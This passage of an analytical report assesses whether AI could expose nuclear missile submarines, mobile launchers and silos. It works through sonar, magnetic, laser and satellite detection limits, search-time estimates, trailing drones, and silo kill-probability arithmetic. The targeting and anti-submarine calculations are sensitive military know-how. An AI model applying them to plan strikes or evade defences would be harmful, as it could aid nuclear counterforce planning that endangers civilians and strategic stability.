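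| Transmission loss | Strength the sound loses on its way to the sensor | 80 |
| Noise level | Background noise from waves, ships and animals | 60 |
| Array gain | Benefit of combining many underwater microphones, which favours sound from one direction over noise from all directions | 25 |
| Detection threshold | How far the signal must stand out for the system to report it without too many false alarms | 5 |

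The source level of 120 matches a figure Stefanick cites from an early-2000s Chinese source for China's Type 094 missile submarine. In the simplest case, sound spreads evenly in all directions, and the transmission loss is 20 × log₁₀(distance in metres). At 10 kilometres the loss is 80 decibels and the signal excess is zero, so the detection range is 10 kilometres.

| Change from the example | Detection range | Area within range |
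|---|---|---|
| None | 10 km | 314 km² |
| Hull 10 decibels quieter | 3.2 km | 31 km² |
| Algorithm that lowers the detection threshold by 6 decibels | 20 km | 1,250 km² |
| Both | 6.3 km | 125 km² |
| Background noise 20 decibels higher | 1 km | 3 km² |

Making a submarine 6 decibels quieter cancels out a 6-decibel improvement in the detection algorithm. The improved algorithm extends detection range more in waters where the surface and seabed trap sound and force it to spread sideways. There, 6 decibels can quadruple the range.

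Natural variation can easily exceed changes of this size. Stefanick reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by 20 decibels, a factor of 100, between winter and summer. On the slope east of Hainan, where China bases missile submarines, a small change in direction can alter transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Such variation can shorten detection ranges more than decades of work to make submarines quieter has.

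### Machine learning on passive sonar

A Chinese naval study reported by Stefanick estimated how far away American passive sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, between Okinawa and Miyako Island. Each estimate is a wide range because noise and transmission loss are uncertain.

| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
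| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Missile submarines on patrol move slowly, so the shorter detection ranges apply. Ranges between two quiet submarines can be even shorter. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

AI can lower the detection threshold for submarines, although it cannot make a submarine louder or the sea quieter. Sonar software classifies faint patterns as either submarines or noise. If it classifies a million patterns an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every million, it produces about 8,800 false alarms a year. Operators therefore set the threshold high and accept that they will miss faint submarines. Software that is better at telling a submarine from a trawler or a whale lets them lower the threshold without getting more false alarms.

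Listening for longer also helps, but the returns diminish steeply. For a detector that only measures sound energy, listening ten times as long lowers the detection threshold by about 5 decibels. To gain 20 decibels, a system that listens for one minute would have to listen for 10,000 minutes, or about a week, and the submarine would have moved on by then. If the submarine emits a perfectly steady tone and the detector knows exactly what to look for, the same gain takes 100 minutes. A better algorithm can get closer to this second case by finding regularities in the sound, but moving water scrambles them and submarine designers try to remove them. Stefanick expects that new processing methods will probably not make up for the long decline in submarine noise.

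The US Navy tested one such system in July 2026 during the Rim of the Pacific exercise (RIMPAC) off Hawaii. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating listening devices, and fed their signals to Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX system (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). When the system picked up a new sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent a small update back to the helicopter. The company estimates that each retraining takes less than five minutes, and says crews can monitor eight buoys at once, twice as many as before. A company engineer told Janes that SensorMAX had done "better than expected" at initial identification (Fabey, *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*).

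These results mostly concern speed and workload. Military Aerospace's *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* describes the purpose as rapidly updating the models that classify sounds. A crew that can watch twice as many buoys can search more water, but each buoy still picks up the same sounds at the same distances, and someone still has to know roughly where to send the helicopter.

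A shortage of data holds back sonar AI as well. *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI*, by US Navy officer Pfau, lists the obstacles as scarce data, dataset preparation, the need to keep updating models, and trust between operators and machines. *Self-Supervised Pre-Training for Passive Sonar* (Pelham, 2025) tested a method in which a model learns general patterns from unlabelled recordings before learning to detect ships. This reduces the need for labelled examples, but a navy would still need recordings of the submarines it wants to find, and these are hardest to get for the quietest boats.

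Sanchez based the judgement that progress is "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary" on the unclassified literature, according to a 2025 seminar summary, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*. Navies may have better algorithms in secret, but these would face the same limits on listening time. Under simple spreading, an algorithm would have to be about 20 decibels better to increase detection range tenfold.

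### Low-frequency active sonar

Active sonar has become more important as submarines have become quieter. It sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so a quiet engine offers no protection. Low frequencies carry furthest and are hard to absorb. At 300 hertz a sound wave is about five metres long, so a coating a few centimetres thick does little to stop it from bouncing off the hull. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, writes that ships and uncrewed vessels can now tow low-frequency sonars that detect submarines at 100 miles (160 kilometres) or more. The range is far shorter at higher frequencies and in shallow water. Stefanick gives typical ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometres for a 10-kilohertz sonar in the Yellow Sea.

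An active sonar pulse has to travel to the submarine and back, so it suffers transmission loss twice. Under spherical spreading, doubling the range adds 12 decibels of loss, compared with 6 for a one-way trip. The pulse reaches the submarine after only one trip, when it is much stronger than the returning echo, so the crew can usually detect the sonar well before it detects them, and steer away. A navy can make evasion harder by putting the transmitter in one place and silent receivers in others, so that the crew knows someone is searching but not where the receivers are.

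AI could help to design pulses, position receivers and separate a submarine's echo from those of the seabed. The crew would still hear the pulse first, because it must reach the submarine before an echo can reach a receiver. Clark's warning concerns American submarines operating near China and Russia, which can fill their home waters with transmitters and receivers, but American missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away.

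### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A submarine's steel slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Patrol aircraft carry magnetic sensors, mainly to confirm a contact that sonar has found. According to Stefanick, the distortion is detectable at about 1,000 metres. Some analysts claim that quantum magnetometers, which measure the field through its effects on atoms, could extend this to 6 kilometres.

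A submarine's magnetic distortion weakens with the cube of distance. In an MIT undergraduate thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Coy (2025) calculates that a sensor ten times as sensitive would detect a submarine only slightly more than twice as far away. Extending the range from 1 kilometre to 6 would require about 216 times the sensitivity, and extending it to 100 kilometres would require a million times. A more sensitive instrument also picks up more disturbances from other sources, so the system must still distinguish a submarine from natural variation. Stefanick adds that decoys imitating a submarine's magnetic signature could easily fool a very sensitive sensor.

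Sanchez similarly concludes that quantum sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* describes military tests of these sensors, including British trials against small submerged objects and Chinese experiments with magnetometers on drones. In the near term, it expects the sensors to improve navigation and give better clues about where to point other sensors, but not to end stealth suddenly.

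Electric and gravitational fields are even less promising for detection. Stefanick reports that a submarine's electric field stands out from natural noise only within tens of metres. Gravity surveys from ships and aircraft can resolve only features at least 1 to 10 kilometres across, too coarse to detect a submarine 170 metres long.

### Satellite radar and lasers

Radar cannot penetrate the sea, but it can map the surface in detail. A moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake and creates slow waves between layers of water, and some of this disturbance can reach the surface. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union began studying whether satellites could detect it. In Chinese simulations, as in the published American work, radar can sometimes identify a wake, but the chance of doing so "decreases dramatically" if the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. A missile submarine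 on patrol is usually slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that satellite radar could reliably detect one without a high rate of false alarms.

Wake detection is a more open question than magnetic detection. The magnetic signal follows a simple law, but the surface pattern depends on how the wake, the layers of water and the weather interact in complicated ways. An AI with excellent ocean models might recognise patterns that people have missed, but better software will not recover a pattern that wind and waves have already erased.

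Lasers can detect submerged objects, but only at fairly shallow depths. The *Non-acoustic Sub Detection Primer* says a US Navy mine-hunting laser can reach 200 metres. Missile submarines can dive somewhat deeper than that, and the light must travel down and back. If the light loses about two-thirds of its strength every 25 metres, only about one part in 3,000 returns from a depth of 100 metres, even before other losses. About one part in ten million returns from 200 metres. Making the laser 100 times as powerful would extend its reach by less than 60 metres.

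China's Guanlan project, a plan to study the upper ocean with satellite lasers, has caused concern because its scientists described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean". Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 one-joule pulses a second to hit a submarine three times in one pass, which would take a laser of about two kilowatts. Clouds would block the laser much of the time. They cover 50 to nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season.

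The number of satellites needed is a less serious obstacle than getting the light through cloud or deep water, which cheaper satellites would not make easier. A rough calculation suggests that about 8,000 satellites could cover the Earth once a day, if tracks 100 metres apart were close enough to cross most submarines. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) notes that SpaceX already had more than 5,800 Starlink satellites in orbit in April 2024, and that the cost of launching a kilogram had fallen from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500.

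### Combining many sensors

The most ambitious proposal is to combine all of these methods, so that several weak signals add up to a reliable detection. Suppose a sonar and a magnetic sensor each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 looks. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same place only once in a million looks. Operators can then lower both detection thresholds and find fainter submarines. The benefit shrinks if something, such as a good decoy, triggers both sensors at once. Both sensors must also be close enough to detect the submarine, and a magnetic sensor has a very short range.

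China is building a network of this kind under a programme called Transparent Ocean. Sullivan (2026) lists five layers: satellites, platforms in the air and on the sea surface, underwater platforms, a grid of cables and sensors on the seabed, and an AI system called the "Deep Blue Brain" that combines their data. Sullivan judges the programme to be still far from mature. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, see it as more of a present danger. They describe a joint exercise in August 2025 in which Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications and shared sea and weather data in real time.

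Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told a US congressional commission that China is developing a layered submarine detection network within the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Beyond it, Chinese submarine hunting is much more limited. In a war over Taiwan, American attack submarines would have to operate inside the chain, but American missile submarines would not. The network therefore currently does more to protect China's own missile submarines than to threaten American ones.

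A stronger claim comes from a 2025 study led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, reported by Stephen Chen in the South China Morning Post. The study suggests that an AI system meant to hunt even the quietest submarines in real time could make it nearly impossible for submarines to survive in a naval conflict. But hunting a submarine in a known area is much easier than finding one in an ocean, which is too large for a helicopter to search.

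Any such network also has to transmit its data. Sensors that share raw recordings can find fainter signals than sensors that share only their results, but raw recordings need far more bandwidth. Radio does not work under water, and sound carries little data over long distances. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution describes "basic problems of physics" that limit communication with underwater drones (O'Connor, 2026, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*). According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Jones and David Victor argue in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven networks of sensors and weapons, and that stealth will matter more than connectivity. Seabed cables avoid much of the problem, but a navy can lay and guard them far more easily near its own coast than in mid-ocean.

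### Which limits superhuman AI could lift

In 2020, researchers at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s because they expected many kinds of sensing to improve faster than ways of hiding submarines. Sanchez's forecast covers much of the same period and reaches the opposite conclusion. The Australian forecast relied on broad technological trends, whereas Sanchez estimated what each sensor could do. Sanchez's approach is more convincing for today's technologies because a trend towards better magnetic sensors, for example, does not overcome the cube law. That approach is less reliable for predicting what much faster research could produce.

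Sanchez rejects quantum and advanced acoustic sensors because they do not address what currently limits detection, and lasers and satellites because they would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. Superhuman AI might achieve some advances that now seem implausible, so the case against lasers and satellites is weaker than the case against quantum and acoustic sensors.

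| Method | Limits that would bind any intelligence | Limits that better engineering might lift |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Background noise; the best result any algorithm can get from a given recording | Poor ocean models, scarce training data, cost of sensors |
| Active sonar | Two-way loss; the submarine receives the pulse first | Confusing echoes, number and placement of receivers |
| Magnetic sensors | Signal falls with the cube of distance | Sensor noise, size and price |
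| Satellite radar | Water blocks radar; wind and waves erase weak wakes | Wake models, frequency of satellite passes |
| Lasers | Water absorbs and scatters light; cloud blocks it | Laser power, number of satellites |
| Combined sensors | Slow underwater communication; no gain where only one sensor is in range | Software, cables, cost of covering large areas |

Sanchez finds that AI helps with passive sonar, but there is a limit to how much it can help. According to statistical theory, any recording has a best possible trade-off between missed submarines and false alarms, which an AI can approach but not beat. The remaining room for improvement depends on how well the software models the submarine's sound and the surrounding water. A superhuman AI might predict noise and transmission loss much better than today's models do, which could gain many decibels in some places and very few in others.

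Superhuman AI could plausibly make missile submarines easier to find by making ordinary sensors very cheap and using them in enormous numbers. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take at least 32,000 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres, 8,000 with a range of 20 kilometres, or more than three million with a range of 1 kilometre. An economy run largely by AI might be able to build tens of thousands of deep-sea sensors, but placing, powering and connecting them across an ocean would take time, and a rival would probably notice. The same industry could also build quieter submarines and better decoys. Fetter and Sankaran argue that new technologies in general may expose nuclear forces but may also help to hide them.

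An AI might also discover a signal that nobody has thought of. This is hard to rule out, but a submarine can be detected only through its effects on its surroundings, and navies have studied the obvious effects for decades. A newly discovered effect would still have to be distinguishable from the ocean's background noise at a useful distance.

Sanchez's conclusion applies only to submarine forces that a summary of the study calls "currently survivable". American submarines are the least vulnerable to better sonar because they are probably the quietest in the world and have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. China's are noisier and stay closer to home, in waters where US attack submarines may look for them. In 2018 a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress that China's submarines were still too quiet for the United States to be highly certain of finding them in a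 crisis. Improving sonar by a few decibels could make a large difference against submarines that are already close to being detectable.

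## From detecting one submarine to destroying a whole fleet

After a navy hears a possible submarine, it must work out whether the sound comes from a missile submarine, an attack submarine or a trawler. To sink a missile submarine, it must then locate it, keep track of it and bring a weapon to it. To disarm an enemy, the navy must do this for every missile submarine at sea at nearly the same time, because the first sinking could alert the enemy government while its other submarines can still fire.

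A submarine's last known position also goes out of date quickly. If a boat moves at 5 knots (about 9 kilometres an hour) after its pursuers lose contact, it may be anywhere in a growing circle:

area = π × (speed × time)²

The circle covers about 2 square nautical miles after ten minutes, 79 after an hour, and about 45,000 after 24 hours. That last area is about 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than England.

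Suppose a hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects any submarine within 10 kilometres on either side. It sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, but a day after the submarine was last located, the circle of its possible positions is growing by almost 13,000 square kilometres an hour. It would take about 65 such hunters just to match that growth. Vice Admiral Richard Seif, commander of the US Navy's submarine force, testified that the Navy has 48 attack submarines (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Part of Your World*, 2026). Aircraft search faster, and coastlines or knowledge of a submarine's habits can rule out parts of the circle, but a day-old position is still of little use.

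### How long a search takes

Stefanick estimates how long ten American attack submarines would need to find five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of home waters. The assumptions favour the hunters. Each missile submarine stays in its own area, whose boundaries the hunters know. Each hunter has the speed and detection range in the example above, gets no false alarms and meets no resistance.

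If the missile submarines kept still, the hunters could find all five in 63 days. But a moving boat may wander into water that a hunter has already checked, so the search becomes a matter of chance:

chance of finding a given boat = 1 − e^(−area swept ÷ area to search)

Sweeping an area equal to the whole search area gives a 63 percent chance of finding a given submarine, and sweeping three times that area gives a 95 percent chance. The larger sweep takes about 180 days and gives only a 77 percent chance of finding all five submarines.

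| Situation | Days for a 95 percent chance of finding each boat |
|---|---|
| Stefanick's example | 180 |
| Hunters detect submarines at 20 km instead of 10 km | 90 |
| Ten times as many hunters | 18 |
| Hunters meet a false contact every 20 hours and spend 10 hours checking it | 270 |
| Patrol area ten times as large, roughly as for American boats | 1,800 |

*Each row after the first scales Stefanick's result for a single change.*

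A sonar algorithm that doubled the detection range would therefore halve the search time. The attacker would need about 1,800 hunters to finish in a single day. Each hunter that found its submarine early would also have to follow it until the others had found theirs.

### Decoys, jamming and false tracks

Stefanick argues that defenders can add uncertainty at every stage of the hunt. During the search, they can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Shallow water makes these decoys more convincing at a distance because it filters out high-pitched sounds that would help identify them. Russia has advertised a drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 kilometres, though outsiders cannot confirm whether it is in service. Noise from ordinary shipping also helps hide submarines, and background noise in the Barents Sea has recently been rising by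 about 10 decibels a decade.

Tracking software joins successive contacts into a track. A new contact may fit several tracks, and false alarms can form a convincing track of a submarine that does not exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, the software can lose the real target even with unlimited computing power. A more capable AI could reduce false alarms, but only as far as the sensors' data allow. Defenders can also jam the sensors or attack the links between them.

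An attacker could avoid having to search for submarines by following each one from port. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the follower has to keep manoeuvring to work out where its target is. To do this, it must be quiet and, in most cases, faster than the target. American submarines had these advantages over Soviet ones in the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

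A missile submarine can also lead a follower past friendly sensors, a manoeuvre that Cold War analysts called delousing. In 1972 the CIA judged that the Soviet navy probably considered trailing Western missile submarines "risky and unworkable", partly because of delousing.

### Why home waters favour the defender

Sensors and drones, like seabed cables, are much easier to use near home. A defender can recharge drones at nearby stations and fly patrol aircraft under its own air defences. It can use active sonar freely because it has little need to hide, and it can lay remotely controlled minefields. An attacker has to bring its equipment a long way and operate it in secret. AI may also help the defender more, because fixed sensors can record the same waters for years, which provides better training data.

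While the attacker searches for the missile submarine, the defender searches for the attacker. If the defender is three times as likely to find the attacker on a given day as the attacker is to find the submarine, the defender will succeed first about three times in four. The defender can improve these odds by adding sensors.

Stefanick therefore expects protection to improve faster than the threat and missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond. Any surveillance system large enough to cover an ocean would also be visible, giving the other side time to prepare decoys and jamming.

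The forecast depends on the United States, China and Russia improving their technology roughly in parallel. Stefanick considers AI mainly as a way to classify sounds and create deceptive signals. A superhuman AI that accelerated all weapons research could give one state better sensors, quieter drones and more factories before its rivals could respond. The geographical advantages would remain but might not be enough if the attacker's equipment were a generation ahead.

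### Drones that follow submarines from port

Large numbers of cheap underwater drones could, in principle, wait outside a port and follow every missile submarine that left. *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* (Baker, 2024) argues that the United States should assume that drones will eventually be able to track its missile submarines. A submarine would struggle to hear a small, slow drone, and would reveal its own position if it used active sonar to search for it. AI could coordinate swarms of drones, and losing a drone would kill no one. Baker expects drone designers to adapt faster than the builders of crewed submarines, but acknowledges that propulsion, energy storage and sonar all need to improve first.

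Similar warnings have circulated for about a decade. In The Independent's *Trident*, Paul Ingram, then head of the British think tank BASIC, warned that drones could make Britain's submarines vulnerable. Brixey Williams (2016) listed what a trailing drone would need, including a speed above about 25 knots and the ability to operate continuously without docking. Gates (2016) replied in *Is the SSBN Deterrent Vulnerable to Autonomous Drones?* that few of the sensors a drone could carry would detect a deeply submerged submarine. No publicly known drone yet combines the speed and endurance Brixey Williams listed with enough stealth to follow a submarine unnoticed.

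#### Speed and endurance

Moving quickly through water takes a lot of energy. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of a large drone with an improved power source. The drone could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour (about 12 days), but only 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour (30 hours). If the crew of a nuclear-powered submarine suspected a drone was following them, they could speed up and stay ahead until it ran out of energy.

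| Drone | Claimed range (nautical miles) | Days it could follow a boat at 5 knots | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUV-300 (China) | 450 | 4 | Exhibited in 2024; current status unclear |
| AJX002 (China) | About 1,000 | 8 | Paraded in September 2025 |
| Dive-XL (United States) | Over 2,000 | 17 | Chosen for a US Navy development programme in March 2026 |
| 40-metre designs (China) | 3,000 under water | 25 | In sea trials in late 2025 |
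| Orca (United States) | About 6,500 | 54 | About five years late |

*The ranges come from Sullivan (2026), in *Uncrewed and Undersea*, Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*, and Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*. The number of days assumes that each drone can achieve its full range at 5 knots.*

American missile submarines usually patrol for more than two months, longer than any of these drones could follow them. The two longest ranges also depend on diesel engines, which are noisy and need air. Horowitz gives the 40-metre Chinese drones a range of 18,500 kilometres, but according to Sullivan, the builder claims that range only on the surface.

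A small nuclear reactor would remove the energy limit. Russia's Poseidon shows that a nuclear-powered drone is possible, and Vladimir Putin said in July 2026 that work on it had reached its final stage. But Poseidon is a very large nuclear-armed torpedo, not a quiet drone for trailing submarines. Stefanick expects that a reactor-powered drone quiet enough for that would cost nearly as much as a crewed attack submarine.

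#### Communication and cost

Drones with limited endurance could work in relays, each handing the submarine over to the next. Nobody would know in advance where a handover would happen, so replacements would have to be waiting throughout the patrol area. Stefanick assumes that a drone can call another from 10 kilometres away. Covering 10 million square kilometres would then take about 100,000 drones on station, plus many more in transit or under repair. Doubling the communication range would cut the number to 25,000, but the louder signals would be easier for the submarine to detect, and even 10 kilometres is probably too far for secret communication.

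At $1 million each, 100,000 drones would cost $100 billion before maintenance, and today's large drones cost more than that apiece. Sullivan puts the cost of the Orca programme at about $885 million, with one prototype delivered by 2023. Australia is investing A$1.7 billion in its Ghost Shark drones, according to Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy’s Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?*. Superhuman AI might make drones much cheaper to build and better at following a submarine without human help. Enabling them to communicate over long distances without being heard would be harder.

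A leader considering a disarming strike would want to know that every drone was still tracking its submarine. To report this, each drone would have to send a signal or surface, which could reveal it or cause it to lose the submarine.

#### American and Chinese programmes in 2026

Bruce Jones of Brookings told O'Connor in November 2026 that the United States has "no major operational program" for large underwater drones. The Navy's newest effort, the Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform, is still in development. Anduril, which makes the Dive-XL, is to demonstrate its vehicle at length. Two other firms are working on concept definition and design studies, according to Marine Technology News' *KONGSBERG, Oceaneering to Support Autonomous Defense Combat Program for XLUUV* (2026).

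China appears to be ahead. It displayed eight extra-large drones at its September 2025 parade. Sullivan counts all eight as operational, but Jones says outsiders cannot tell whether they are in service or a form of misdirection. Chinese plans for these drones include reconnaissance, mine-laying and ambushing submarines near ports and in important waterways. An ambush takes much less energy than a long pursuit, but it would miss submarines already at sea.

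Defenders are also learning to find drones. In a July 2026 exercise with American, British and Australian equipment, a seabed sonar system repeatedly detected and tracked medium and large drones, according to a company press release in Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026). This result does not show how well the system would work against an enemy drone designed to avoid it. Enemies can also capture drones. In September 2026 Iran displayed a drone that it had reportedly captured in the Strait of Hormuz and that closely resembled an American-designed model (Sutton, *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model*, 2026).

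Seif told the commission that the near-term danger from Chinese drones and other deployable sensors was "fleeting detections" of American submarines, which he considered manageable. A fleeting detection falls far short of continuous tracking, but a better-equipped force could use it to decide where to start looking.

### Which fleets are most exposed

American missile submarines patrol alone in the open Atlantic and Pacific. Seif testified that more than 20 US submarines of all types were at sea that day, "all unlocated". A navy cannot be certain that its submarines are unlocated, since some Soviet crews never knew that American boats were following them. But his claim is plausible because the patrol areas are large and the boats are quiet. Missile submarines are most predictable when they enter or leave port, and the US Navy guards them on the way to deep water.

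Russia's missile submarines mostly stay in two bastions thousands of kilometres apart, one in the Barents and Kara seas and the other in the Sea of Okhotsk, on its Pacific coast. An attacker would have to succeed in both. Stefanick thinks the newest Russian boats may be nearly as quiet as American ones. However, since Finland joined NATO, the alliance's territory has come within 200 kilometres of the most sensitive northern bases.

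China's missile submarines are probably noisier than Russia's newest. To reach the open Pacific, they would have to pass through straits that the United States and Japan monitor, but they may not need to go that far. Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, the head of US naval intelligence, told the commission that their missiles can now reach parts of the United States from protected waters near China. In a war over Taiwan, American attack submarines would also have other urgent work, such as sinking Chinese ships and protecting aircraft carriers. Stefanick's example assigns ten to hunt in Chinese waters and ten to hunt in Russian waters, which together is over 40 percent of the force.

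Britain and France have the least margin for loss because each may have only one missile submarine at sea. Satellites can spot the boats in port, so an attacker would need to destroy those and find just one more. A random search would be unlikely to succeed, since that submarine could be almost anywhere in a large part of the Atlantic, but a single drone or submarine could track it by following it from its base. If the attack succeeded, Britain would have no deterrent left, while France would still have any nuclear-armed aircraft that survived. Either country could send out a second submarine in a crisis if one were ready, but a surprise attack in peacetime would leave no time to do so.

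## Finding mobile missiles and destroying silos

An attacker needs accurate missiles to destroy silos and has to find mobile launchers before it can destroy them. AI could help with both tasks, but most of the improvement in destroying silos came from ordinary engineering before modern AI existed.

### The arithmetic of a silo strike

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half of its warheads land. A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within a certain distance, called the lethal radius, which depends on the warhead's yield and the silo's strength. For a warhead that works:

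chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

If a warhead's circular error probable (CEP) equals its lethal radius against a silo, it has a 50 percent chance of destroying the silo. Halving the CEP quadruples the exponent in the kill probability formula, which raises the chance to 94 percent. Halving it again raises the chance above 99.99 percent.

In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press (2023) assumes a 335-kiloton warhead and a silo that can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, about 200 times atmospheric pressure. A standard formula gives a lethal radius of about 234 metres. The table below also assumes that one warhead in five fails.

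| CEP | One working warhead | Two warheads, some of which fail | Three warheads, some of which fail | Silos left out of 200 (two warheads each / three each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 m | 25% | 36% | 48% | 129 / 103 |
| 183 m | 68% | 79% | 90% | 42 / 19 |
| 90 m | 99% | 96% | 99% | 9 / 2 |
| 60 m | Nearly 100% | 96% | 99% | 8 / 2 |

According to Press, half the warheads from the best American ballistic missile of the mid-1980s would land within 183 metres of their target, and by 2010 that distance was 90 to 120 metres. New fuzes, which adjust the height at which a warhead explodes, have since had about the same effect as reducing the distance to 60 metres. Press calculates that two Minuteman III warheads had a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have a 96 percent chance today.

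If one warhead in five fails, two warheads aimed at the same silo will both fail 4 percent of the time, so better accuracy cannot raise the chance of destroying the silo above 96 percent. A third warhead would help, but planners used to avoid sending one because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects another arriving soon after. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that accuracy removes most of this problem. An accurate first warhead destroys the silo if it works, so it doesn't matter whether its explosion disturbs the others, and if it fails there is usually no explosion.

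However, to attack all 400 American silos with three warheads each, Russia would need 1,200 warheads, two-thirds of those it has deployed. On average, about three silos would survive.

Stronger silos no longer solve the problem either. Making a silo eight times as strong halves the radius within which a warhead can destroy it. For a missile with a CEP of 183 metres, that would have cut a working warhead's chance of destroying the silo from 68 to 25 percent. With a CEP of 60 metres, the warhead would still destroy the stronger silo 93 percent of the time.

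With greater accuracy, an attacker can also use smaller warheads, which could greatly reduce civilian deaths. The lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so a missile with half the CEP needs only one-eighth of the yield to be equally effective.

### Critics of the "new era of counterforce"

Lieber and Press calculate a rise from 9 to 90 percent in a submarine warhead's chance of destroying a silo. Leaving aside warheads that fail, that would require the ratio of lethal radius to circular error probable to grow about fivefold. In their Belfer Center brief, they attribute the rise to better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position at launch. They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate even an arsenal of 200 hardened silos.

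Lieber and Press's critics mostly object to the conclusions the two draw from such figures. Carr and MacDonald, then both at MIT, accepted that many technologies are improving but denied that this shows a dramatically new era has begun. They wanted much stronger evidence for the claims that further arms reductions no longer make sense and that arms racing is nearly inevitable. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are vulnerable.

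Press replies that sceptics tend to judge each sensor separately and focus on the flaws of its first version, whereas the United States has always hunted mobile targets using many sensors together and years of peacetime observation. The point is fair for mobile launchers, but it does not address the objection about American submarines.

None of these objections undermines the arithmetic of attacking silos. A state that relies on silos now has to build more of them than an attacker has warheads to spare, or be ready to fire its missiles before the attack lands. Superhuman AI would add little to a nuclear attacker's chances against silos, but it could matter more by making very small or even conventional warheads sufficient. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a 0.3-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 10 to 15 metres could destroy a hardened silo, and expects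 AI to automate much of the work on guidance.

### Launchers in garrison and on the road

According to Pimpale, Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime and would disperse them in a crisis. An attacker knows where the garrisons are. In a surprise peacetime attack, launchers parked there would be easier to destroy than silos, and the attacker would hardly need satellite tracking.

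Launchers are much harder to find and destroy once they disperse. The best-known attempt was in the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes in 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) recounts that aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers and special forces about 20 more. The official American survey of the air war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any launchers. Most of the objects the aircraft hit were probably decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers to the sensors.

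American forces prepared much more thoroughly for the 2003 invasion of Iraq than they had in 1991. Fifteen intelligence agencies and commands mapped the roads and hiding places that Scuds might use, but no Scuds appeared, so the new methods were not tested. The performance of sensors in 1991 is a poor guide to how well today's would work, but missile crews can still use the tactics that defeated the older sensors.

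Fetter and Sankaran also point out that satellites unable to follow launchers on the road might still detect preparations to move them. An attacker that expected war could then strike before the launchers left their bases.

### Satellite coverage and its cost

Small satellites have made frequent photographs cheap. Fetter and Sankaran compare France's SPOT satellites of the late 1980s, which cost $200 million each and could show details about 10 metres across, with the American company Planet's SkySats, which cost less than $5 million each and can show details half a metre across. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a place about six times a day, and the company plans to raise this to as many as 30 times.

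These satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both for only about 30 percent of hours on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States and found that all four were visible at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours. Pimpale notes that an attacker could wait for good weather. But a launcher force spread across Russia would require clear skies over far more than four places, and the attacker would have to be ready whenever that happened.

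Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected as the satellite moves to form a detailed image. Moving-target indication detects vehicles by the slight change in frequency their motion causes in the echo. This is harder from orbit, because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more than a truck's does. Even so, Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite detected passenger vehicles moving at only 8 kilometres an hour.

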